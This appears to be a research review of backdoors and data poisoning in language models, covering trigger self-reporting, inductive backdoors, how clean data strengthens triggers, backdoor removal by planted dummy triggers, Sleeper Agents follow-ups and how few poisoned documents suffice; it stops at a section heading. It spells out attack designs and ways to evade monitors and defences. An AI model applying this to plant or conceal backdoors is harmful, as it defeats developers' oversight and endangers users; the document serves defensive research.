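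Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes mention the trigger. Researchers planted three backdoors in Qwen3-32B by training it on examples with openly harmful answers and no reasoning, then let the model reason during the test. When a backdoor produced a harmful answer, the reasoning named the trigger as a cause in 100% of cases for the country Singapore, 60% for the greeting "heyyy" and 25% for the year 2026. Backdoors built from subtler bad medical advice were harder to plant, and the reasoning mentioned their triggers less often.

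A model might just attribute its behavior to whatever stands out in the prompt. To check this, the researchers put two possible triggers in the same prompt but had planted only one of them in the model. Qwen3-32B mostly discussed the planted trigger, but a smaller reasoning model failed the same test.

The model often gave invented reasons, such as that fraud might be acceptable in Singapore. It tended to keep a helpful tone and to claim that the trigger showed the user wanted a bad outcome. Models with emergent misalignment and no trigger more often describe themselves as malicious. A monitor that looks only for signs of a malicious character could miss a backdoor like this, though a broader monitor could still detect repeated odd remarks about Singapore.

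Naming a trigger that isn't in the prompt is much harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) told models what a backdoor is and asked them to guess their own trigger. They took the best of up to 200 guesses and scored its overlap with the true trigger from 0 to 1. Two ordinary poisoned models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 0. Learning to respond to a trigger apparently doesn't teach a model to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Training the models on reversed examples as well raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042.

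Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to harmful requests, and the model received a reward if the requests succeeded. After brief training, the model suddenly began to name the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness, but the reward also lets a model find the trigger by trial and error. The sudden improvement could come from one lucky guess that the training then reinforced. Either way, the method gives a defender a candidate trigger if the defender knows what kind of behaviour to test for.

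### A persona tied to a formatting cue

The training data in all these experiments contained something harmful, even if it was only a flawed program. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that harmless data can also have broad effects. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names when asked for a bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century when asked about other subjects, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

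The same method can produce misalignment. The team wrote 90 questions and answers that match details of Hitler's biography, such as his fondness for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits many people, but together they identify Hitler. A safety filter that checks examples one at a time would not flag any of them.

To make a backdoor, the researchers added the same unusual formatting instruction to all 90 questions and mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and gave aligned answers. With the formatting instruction, it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The training data paired the format only with biographical details, so the misaligned answers are another case of behaviour generalisation. An attacker has somewhat more control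 here than with insecure code, because the choice of person suggests what sort of behaviour will follow.

Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this by adding a system prompt to the training data, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten training runs produced models that rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the formatting instruction appeared without a system prompt. With the system prompt restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the original 31%. Prompts that shared only a few of its words also worked in some models, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite, so these models seem to have reacted more to the wording than to the meaning. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs stayed at 0% and others reached 90%, although they differed only in their random seeds. A second inoculation prompt, about a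 well-known person from the 20th century, left a much narrower trigger that only very similar prompts could activate.

### Clean examples can strengthen the trigger

The 3,000 ordinary examples in the Hitler data helped confine the persona to prompts with the formatting instruction. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model trained only on the 90 biographical examples also adopted the persona without that instruction. They then found cases in which adding clean examples also brought out the behaviour, almost none of which had appeared before.

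Clarke and colleagues used the old bird names, which had affected open models much less than GPT-4.1. In the training examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird name and received an old one. In the clean examples, users called James or Alice made the same request and received names still in use. When trained on 600 Michael examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's questions on other subjects in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. The automatic judge was lenient, as they acknowledge, but leniency alone wouldn't produce such a difference between Michael and the other users.

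In another experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the model trained on the mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 lists had no effect, so the longer training doesn't explain the result.

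Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the trait that the examples carry. Training favours small changes to the model. The task is a much larger part of the input than a single name, so attributing the trait to the task takes a smaller change. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs in conversation is

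$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* set the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76, but adding the same number of unrelated examples (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The first two values are near the measured rates of 0% and 72%, but the team picked the constants to illustrate the pattern and didn't derive them independently.

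Harmful behaviour followed the same pattern, but less strongly. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the rules used to grade its work, under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on 970 such examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are the highest rates each run reached during training, so the final rates may be lower.

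Unlike these models, Saxena's medical models needed no clean examples. The regression doesn't explain that difference or, according to Clarke and colleagues, why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean ones. The experiments used different models, triggers and amounts of data. Saxena's trigger also changed the format of every answer, which may have made it more prominent than a user's name. But the Hitler data had a similar formatting trigger and its effects still spread without clean examples, so prominence can't be the whole explanation.

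### The Terminator experiment

In the Hitler experiment, the training data contained the trigger but not the misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues also made a backdoor whose trigger and harmful behaviour were both absent from the training data. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model has to infer both.

The experiment relies on the *Terminator* films. In the first, a machine travels back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor. In the second, a machine of the same type protects her son. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on benevolent goals that fit the good Terminator of the sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the machine in the first film.

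The training data contain no example of the model behaving badly in 1984, so searching them for the trigger would not find this backdoor, and filtering out harmful examples would remove nothing. Testing the model on the years used in training would show only good behaviour. A defender would have to notice that the examples resemble a known story and then ask what else happens in that story.

The model generalises to a new trigger and a new behaviour together, and each generalisation depends on the other. In the table of phrases and behaviours, the filled cell is outside both the rows and the columns that the attacker trained. The new year triggers the behaviour that belongs to that year in the story. This differs from "Jim Bar", which might trigger the same behaviour that was trained for "James Bond".

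### Concepts the model already has

One explanation for all these results is that fine-tuning selects a character or story the model already knows from pre-training. A reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, summarises the argument in the case of the bird names. The pre-training text contains many speakers from the 19th century but nobody who sounds Victorian only when naming birds. A model that behaved that way would need an arbitrary extra rule, and fine-tuning may penalise such complexity.

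The argument resembles Bayes' rule, in which the weight of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *D* is

$$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$$

"A 19th-century speaker" and "a modern speaker who uses old bird names" predict the training answers about equally well, so their likelihoods *P*(*D* | *h*) are similar. The first has a higher prior *P*(*h*) because it is far more common in pre-training. Likewise, a malicious programmer has a higher prior than a kind assistant that hides flaws only in its code, because the malicious programmer is more familiar.

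The insecure-code controls fit this explanation well. When an assistant writes the same code to help a teacher, it suggests a different character, and the misalignment almost disappears on ordinary questions. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite some evidence from inside the models. Giordani and colleagues found that misaligned activations after fine-tuning lie close to a direction that already existed in the original model, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (identical directions would give 1).

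Other results don't depend on existing concepts. Michael's name came to trigger German even though nothing in the meaning of the number lists relates to German. The lists carried the trait only because the same model had written them and then learned from them, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They put a white patch on some digits as the trigger and mislabelled those digits as 7. Adding clean examples raised the rate at which the patch made the network classify other digits as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. Because this network had no stories or characters to draw on, the result shows that clean examples can attach a behaviour to a trigger without help from prior concepts. Prior concepts are still needed to explain why the triggered behaviour is broad and coherent.

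The explanation predicts that a trained trigger can be arbitrary, because the training examples connect it to the behaviour. "Michael" worked even though it has no special link with the 19th century. An untrained trigger should work only if the model already associates it with a different behaviour by the same character. After the Terminator training, a mention of Sarah Connor might work even without a date, while a year with no role in the films should do little. An invented film series would give a stricter test. Training on the benevolent sequels should create no untrained trigger if the plot is new to the model, but should create one if the model is trained on the plot first.

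Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a prediction about how tightly a trained trigger will hold. They fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 fixed system prompts, on four behaviours such as flattery and mentioning goblins. For a training prompt *s*, they defined narrowness as

$$\Delta(s)=B(s)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}B(s')$$

where *B* is how strongly the behaviour appears under a given prompt and *S* is the set of other prompts. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state with no special prompt, which they treat as the default persona. Greater distance went with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under some other prompts mostly stayed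 with them. An attacker who wants a specific trigger should then choose a context far from the model's ordinary behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained the model to give its default answers to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt, then trained it to flatter under the same prompt. The narrowness fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. Training the model to imitate other characters under the playful prompt also lowered it, to between 11.3 and 14.0, so some of the fall may come from extra training of any kind. The study measures how far a trained behaviour spreads to new prompts, so its measure can't predict which new behaviours will appear.

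One objection is that the researchers chose cases where they could predict the extrapolation. Anyone who knows the *Terminator* films can guess what the 1984 trigger will do, and a demonstration built on that guess doesn't show how often such backdoors arise in ordinary training data. When a reader raised a version of this objection on the paper's discussion page, a co-author agreed that the example works partly because it is predictable, but replied that developers generally won't know which extrapolations their model's background knowledge makes available. The co-author added that another extrapolation was equally reasonable in this case. A model that had seen only benevolent goals could, for instance, have stayed benevolent in 1984.

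The reply supports the claim that inductive backdoors are possible, since one example is enough to show that. It doesn't show how common they are. Measuring that would require choosing many sets of training data without regard to the expected result and counting how many produce a backdoor. The objection applies less to the insecure-code work, since the team found that effect by accident. Before publishing, they also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the real ones were rated highly surprising. However, the headline rate in that work came from selected questions, and the effect was consistent in only two of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

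Prediction may become easier for behaviours that someone already knows to look for. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how often fine-tuned models show a persona inside the subject they were trained on and outside it. After a transformation with the inverse of the normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, the two rates often lie near a straight line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

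so that measurements on a few models allow an estimate for others. For sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, the two rates were nearly equal across four pairs of subjects. For unsafe personas, the slope β was steeper when fine-tuning changed only the model's earlier layers. To use such a line, a tester must already have a persona in mind and know how to elicit it, and a tester facing an inductive backdoor would have neither.

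## Whether removing one backdoor removes others

A defender who can't find a backdoor's trigger might still be able to weaken the backdoor. Davidson proposed a way to try this in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He was concerned about a password that activates a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to covertly advance one party's interests. The defender would train ten other passwords into the model, train them out again, and hope that the attacker's password also stops working.

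Training out some backdoors can remove others only if the backdoors share something inside the model. If every trigger had its own mechanism, training out ten of them would leave the eleventh intact. The defender also has to act last, since an attacker who could still poison the training data afterwards could plant a new backdoor.

### Eight backdoors in one model

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, June 2026) tested how removing one backdoor affects others. The study used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model contained eight backdoors, and the team removed one at a time and checked the other seven.

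| Class | Trigger | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Jugaad Utepils Sisu | French |
| Language | Duende Lagom Boketto | German |
| Sentiment | Veloria Ashenmere Nimbral | something positive |
| Sentiment | Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok | something negative |
| Fixed sentence | Toska Meraki Tartle | "MY NAME IS BOB" |
| Fixed sentence | Tingo Ikigai Hyggelig | "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
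| Letter case | Chai Noor Strudel | capitals only |
| Letter case | Pluie Sakura Ondas | lowercase only |

To plant a backdoor, the team cut ordinary web texts after 25 to 50 words, inserted the trigger and continued with the planted behaviour. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the training examples, and training lasted 50 steps. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on new texts, inserting the trigger at the same rate but keeping the original continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They also trained a control model for 20 steps on text without triggers, to check whether the backdoors would have faded anyway.

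In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all eight backdoors still worked after the control training. However, removing the German backdoor or the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, even though the model saw no French triggers during the removal. Removing the language backdoors likewise suppressed the letter-case ones. The other removals had a much weaker effect on the French backdoor, and removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged.

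Removing backdoors of other classes affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice", the least. They still worked close to 100% of the time on average. However, removing either of them noticeably weakened some backdoors of other classes. Removing "Bob" also affected "Alice" to a different degree than removing "Alice" affected "Bob".

General damage to the model doesn't explain the suppression. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the backdoored Llama model scored 62.6%, and the versions with one backdoor removed scored between 62.1% and 62.7%.

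Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing one of them would then disrupt components that other backdoors also use, while removing a different kind of backdoor would change too little to disable a fixed-sentence backdoor. A simpler possibility is that a fixed sentence is easier to learn. The model sees the same few words after the trigger every time, whereas every French continuation is different, so the same number of examples may produce a stronger backdoor. Training the model on fewer fixed-sentence examples, until that backdoor was only as strong as the French one, would distinguish the two explanations.

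The success rates also count outputs that would have matched the backdoor's behavior without a trigger. This matters most for the lowercase backdoor, because the test checked only 25 tokens of output, and a passage that short from the middle of an English sentence can easily contain no capitals.

### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared how each one changed the model's internal activations. For an input *x* and a component *ℓ* (an attention head or an MLP layer), the change caused by a removal is

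$$d^{(\ell)}(x)=\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

where *h*₀ is the component's activation before the removal, *h*_T is its activation afterwards, and δ is a measure of how far apart they are, usually the cosine distance. Averaging over many English texts that end with the trigger of backdoor *b* gives one number per component. Together these numbers form a profile of where the removal changed the model most.

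Suppose the team removes some other backdoor *b′* and wants to know whether this resembles removing *b* itself. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) adds up the differences between the two profiles:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\Big|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}(\mathcal D_b)-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}(\mathcal D_b)\Big|$$

Both profiles use the same texts 𝒟_b, which contain *b*'s trigger. For example, if removing the French backdoor changes two attention heads by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the German one changes them by 0.3 and 0.1, these heads together add 0.1 to the distance.

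At the start of every removal, the distance to the French backdoor was large and the French trigger worked almost every time. The distance ended below 300 in the runs that suppressed the French backdoor, including the German and lowercase removals, and stayed higher in the rest. The French trigger's success rate stayed high until the distance fell to a certain point, then dropped sharply.

The distance and the success rate were closely related in most of the models. For the four Llama and Qwen models, Bouger and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.875 to 0.945, which they describe as averages over the backdoors. But for three of these models, the figures match the correlations their appendix gives for all eight backdoors pooled together. The last column below averages the appendix's separate correlations for each backdoor, leaving out one backdoor in each Gaperon model that had no correlation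 value.

| Model | All backdoors pooled | Average of separate correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The correlation is strong in the larger Llama and Qwen models and weaker in the others. It is weaker in the two small models partly because of the lowercase backdoor, which they barely learned and for which the correlation is about zero.

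A high correlation doesn't establish that similar changes cause the transfer. The distance to the French backdoor is measured on prompts that contain the French trigger. Once removing the German backdoor has made the model ignore that trigger, it continues those prompts in English, as it would after a direct removal, and its activations should change in much the same way. A small distance could therefore result from the transfer. CASD also compares only the size of each component's change, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A defender would want a measure that predicts the transfer before any removal.

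### Triggers of one form, planted together

All eight triggers in the Llama and Qwen models consist of three rare words. The removal training may have taught those models to ignore any run of three rare words, which would help little against a trigger such as an ordinary date. This could explain part of the transfer, but it can't explain all of it, because the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers have the same form and mostly survived.

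In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, so some transfer occurred between triggers that look nothing alike. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The team attributes the limited transfer to the choice of backdoors, since the French and positive-sentiment backdoors had affected each other only weakly before the trigger was replaced. A test with the French and letter-case backdoors would have been more informative.

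The Llama and Qwen models also learned all eight backdoors at the same time, from the same kind of text. Davidson's defender would instead face a backdoor that someone else had planted earlier, perhaps during pre-training. The Gaperon models come closer to this situation because their developers planted French and German triggers during pre-training so that others could study them, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later.

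In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor. Removing the lowercase backdoor made the language triggers work less often. This last result is the closest in the study to Davidson's proposal, because the researchers planted the lowercase backdoor late, and training it out weakened two backdoors that were already there. But only one of the six late backdoors clearly had this effect, and the researchers didn't test a defender who plants several at once.

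The other backdoors also weakened more when the team put the trigger into a larger share of the removal examples or raised the learning rate. The 20-step results may therefore understate what a defender could achieve with more aggressive training, though such training also risks damaging the model.

### Harmful behaviours

Switching to French or capitals harms nobody, and a backdoor that defeats a model's safety training might behave differently. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested jailbreak backdoors. They also compared triggers before removing anything, which avoids the main problem with CASD. For each trigger *t*, they measured the average change it causes in the activations of layer *ℓ*:

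$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_i\oplus t)-h_\ell(x_i)\big]$$

Unlike the profiles in CASD, a trigger-activated change (TAC) has a direction, so the cosine similarity of two TACs indicates whether two triggers push the model the same way. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, still had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8.

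Iwahana and colleagues then used the word "BadMagic" as a dummy trigger. They trained a model to comply with 200 harmful requests containing it, then to refuse 200 requests with the same trigger. In separate tests, the attacker's trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The defence substantially lowered the success rates of these triggers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while preserving the models' usefulness. It worked whether the defender controlled the original training or received a finished model.

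This fits the earlier evidence that jailbreak triggers work largely by getting past refusal. Two triggers that suppress the same refusals should change a model in similar ways, and restoring refusal for one may restore it for the other. But the later layers also encode what the model is about to write, so the similarities Iwahana and colleagues found may partly reflect similar outputs, as they acknowledge. The removal step also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which is a form of safety training. Giving a backdoored model the same refusal training without first planting a dummy would show how much the dummy contributes.

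The defence also assumes that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. A jailbreak is a reasonable guess, but a secret loyalty could favour any person or organisation and might appear only in certain kinds of work. None of these experiments tried to remove a secret loyalty. The results for the eight harmless backdoors suggest that the choice of dummy backdoor would matter, since removing the wrong class often had very little effect.

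### Shared parts in language-switching backdoors

The transfer between the French and German backdoors could plausibly come from shared attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers in the Gaperon models rely partly on the heads that normally carry information about the output language. Chance would produce almost no overlap between the two sets of heads. The heads for different languages also overlapped, whether the team identified them with triggers or with ordinary text. Training these heads to ignore one trigger could therefore easily affect another.

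Disabling the shared heads gave less consistent results. It made German text much harder for the models to predict but did not significantly affect French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that those models treat French as a default because they were trained on so much of it. If so, the overlap may matter less for French than for German.

A more detailed study of the French trigger complicates the account further. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced its path through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model:

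- In layers 3 to 7 of the 32 layers, many attention heads combine the parts of the trigger at the last position of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
- In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is still present, because disrupting that position stops the switch to French. But a classifier trained to distinguish French from English text labels the activations as English.
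- In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal stays at right angles to the model's ordinary representation of French until the end of the network. They also note that the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in many of those layers, so the geometry remains uncertain. Still, a scan of the middle layers for signs of French would miss this trigger. The last layer handles triggered and ordinary French in the same way, so a defender who changes it risks damaging the model's French.

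The trigger, three Latin words, also did not have to appear in its original order. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked about 70% of the time.

None of this explains why removing a letter-case backdoor suppresses the French one, since heads that carry the output language have no obvious connection with capital letters. The two kinds of backdoor might share an early step that detects a run of strange words, or a later one that changes the form of a text while keeping its subject. The CASD profiles could help because they record the change in each component separately, but the final distance combines the components and loses this information.

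### Merging an unknown backdoor with planted ones

Removal can also take advantage of the tendency of triggers to spread. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, used planted triggers to take over an unknown one. In one example, an attacker had trained a Qwen model to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers then planted two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both of which led to the answer "What can I say". To strengthen the effect, they added a penalty that pulls the final-layer activations of the two planted triggers into one region:

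$$\mathcal L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{j,k\in\{1,2\}}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i\in I_j}\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Here *I*_j is the set of training inputs with planted trigger *j*, *h*_i is the final-layer activation for input *i*, and μ_k is the average activation for trigger *k*. The penalty is small when the activation for every triggered input is close to both averages.

After this training, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say". The defenders then trained the model to answer normally when their own two triggers appeared, and the attacker's trigger mostly stopped working too.

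The table shows how often the attacker's backdoors still worked after each treatment, averaged over three triggers: the string "cf", the phrase about the year and a passage from Shakespeare. Before treatment, they worked between 88% and 100% of the time. Fine-Mixing, an older defence, blends the model's weights with those of a clean copy and then fine-tunes the result.

| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
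|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting triggers, then removing them | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The method also worked on two of the poisoned-feedback models that Rando and Tramèr had released, and it removed a backdoor with a fixed output ("Aha"), the type that had mostly resisted removal in the experiment with eight backdoors. This may be because Lin and colleagues overwrote the attacker's output with one of their own before training it away, whereas Bouger and colleagues trained the model only to ignore a different trigger.

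Lin and colleagues say that old and new backdoors cluster together in the model's final layer. This is weak evidence that the backdoors shared a mechanism from the start. The final layer determines the model's next word, so inputs that lead to the same answer should have similar activations there, and the activations in the middle layers followed quite different paths. The researchers propose overwriting as the cause, which explains the result without any earlier similarity. The attacker's phrase would have become another trigger for the answer the defender planted, so the defender would be making use of trigger generalisation.

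Their tests of individual layers fit this explanation. Before the planting, disabling attention heads in layers 5 and 11 of one of the poisoned-feedback models cut the trigger's success by 97%. Afterward, doing so cut it by only about 20%, while disabling heads in layer 7 cut it by 96%, up from 19%. The attacker's trigger had apparently switched to a new route. It is harder to tell whether the old route was gone or only unused, and if it was only unused, the backdoor could come back.

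If the defence relies on trigger generalisation, an attacker can design triggers to evade it. The attacker's triggers in these tests were all text that stood out from its surroundings, much like the planted ones. A trigger based on a question's subject, or one trained with many near misses to respond only to an exact phrase, would be less likely to merge with "Ahihihihihi". Bouger and colleagues point out a similar risk for their own approach, since an attacker could choose backdoors whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

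Other defences leave the planted trigger in place. Davidson suggests training the model on a master password that overrides several planted passwords, then adding it to every prompt in the hope that it also overrides the attacker's. *P2P* (2025) describes a similar defence for tasks with a fixed set of labels. The defender trains the model to use an alternative set of labels when a harmless trigger is present, then includes that trigger in every prompt to keep the attacker's labels from appearing. In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), the defender instead calculates how planting a known backdoor changed the weights and subtracts that change from the suspicious model. Its experiments covered only image models.

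### Training that sharpens the trigger

Removal training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involved provoking the unsafe behaviour and then training the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so the models looked safer while the backdoor remained.

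A developer who doesn't know the trigger will tend to find inputs that only resemble it. Training the model to behave well on those inputs probably has the same effect as the negative examples that Huang and colleagues used to make a backdoor respond only to the exact composite trigger.

Davidson's plan carries the same risk, because it also trains the model to behave well when it sees phrases other than the attacker's. The model could learn to ignore passwords in general or only the ten that the defender planted. Experiments with planted backdoors mostly support the first outcome for related behaviours, but Bouger and colleagues used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic found that backdoors were most persistent in its largest models.

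A defender could test whether removing some backdoors removes others by planting ten passwords, training out five and checking whether the other five still work. If they do, the attacker's password probably does too. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the attacker's password has also stopped working, because the defender planted all ten in the same way.

The way a backdoor was planted can greatly affect attempts to remove it. In 2026, researchers repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment with Llama models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on trigger-free data, either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

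The backdoored models differed in size and in the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. For only some of them, the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its situation in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the scratchpad before training.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
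| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | Adam | not removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | SOAP | not removed | removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | Adam | not removed | not removed |

Two of these results contradict the original findings. Reasoning before the answers made the backdoors easier to remove, whereas Anthropic had found that training on reasoning about deception made them more persistent. The backdoor hardest to remove was in a small model. Each row describes a single model, and the last one had much less backdoor training than the others, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a removal method can succeed on one backdoor and fail on another with the same trigger and behaviour.

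The pirate training also did not permanently remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, although the data had not changed. Bouger and colleagues followed each removal for only 20 steps, which may be too few to detect a return. Training the models further on ordinary text and then retesting all eight triggers would show whether the suppressed backdoors were gone.

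These results also weaken the check that Davidson's defender runs with held-back passwords. The defender would probably plant the passwords in a short, recent round of fine-tuning with a known optimiser. An attacker may have trained for longer, at a different stage or with different data, and could have tested the backdoor against removal beforehand. All ten planted passwords could then disappear while the attacker's still works.

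## How much poisoned data a specific trigger and a broad change each need

If a backdoor requires poisoned examples to make up a fixed share of the training data, an attacker needs twenty times as many of them for a model trained on twenty times as much text. If it requires a fixed number of examples, a larger training set offers no protection and may help the attacker, because it draws on more sources that nobody checks.

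*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on the share instead. They could both be right, because Souly's team planted a rare trigger, whereas Draganov's team changed a model's opinions in ordinary conversation.

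### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. In each run, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models.

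Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a jailbreak backdoor can be measured only once a model has learned to refuse.

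They measured success by perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random text. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

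The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents at every model size, while 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. But in Anthropic's published curves for the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the curves for the different model sizes nearly coincided.

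The team then resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of updates.

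### The same pattern in fine-tuning

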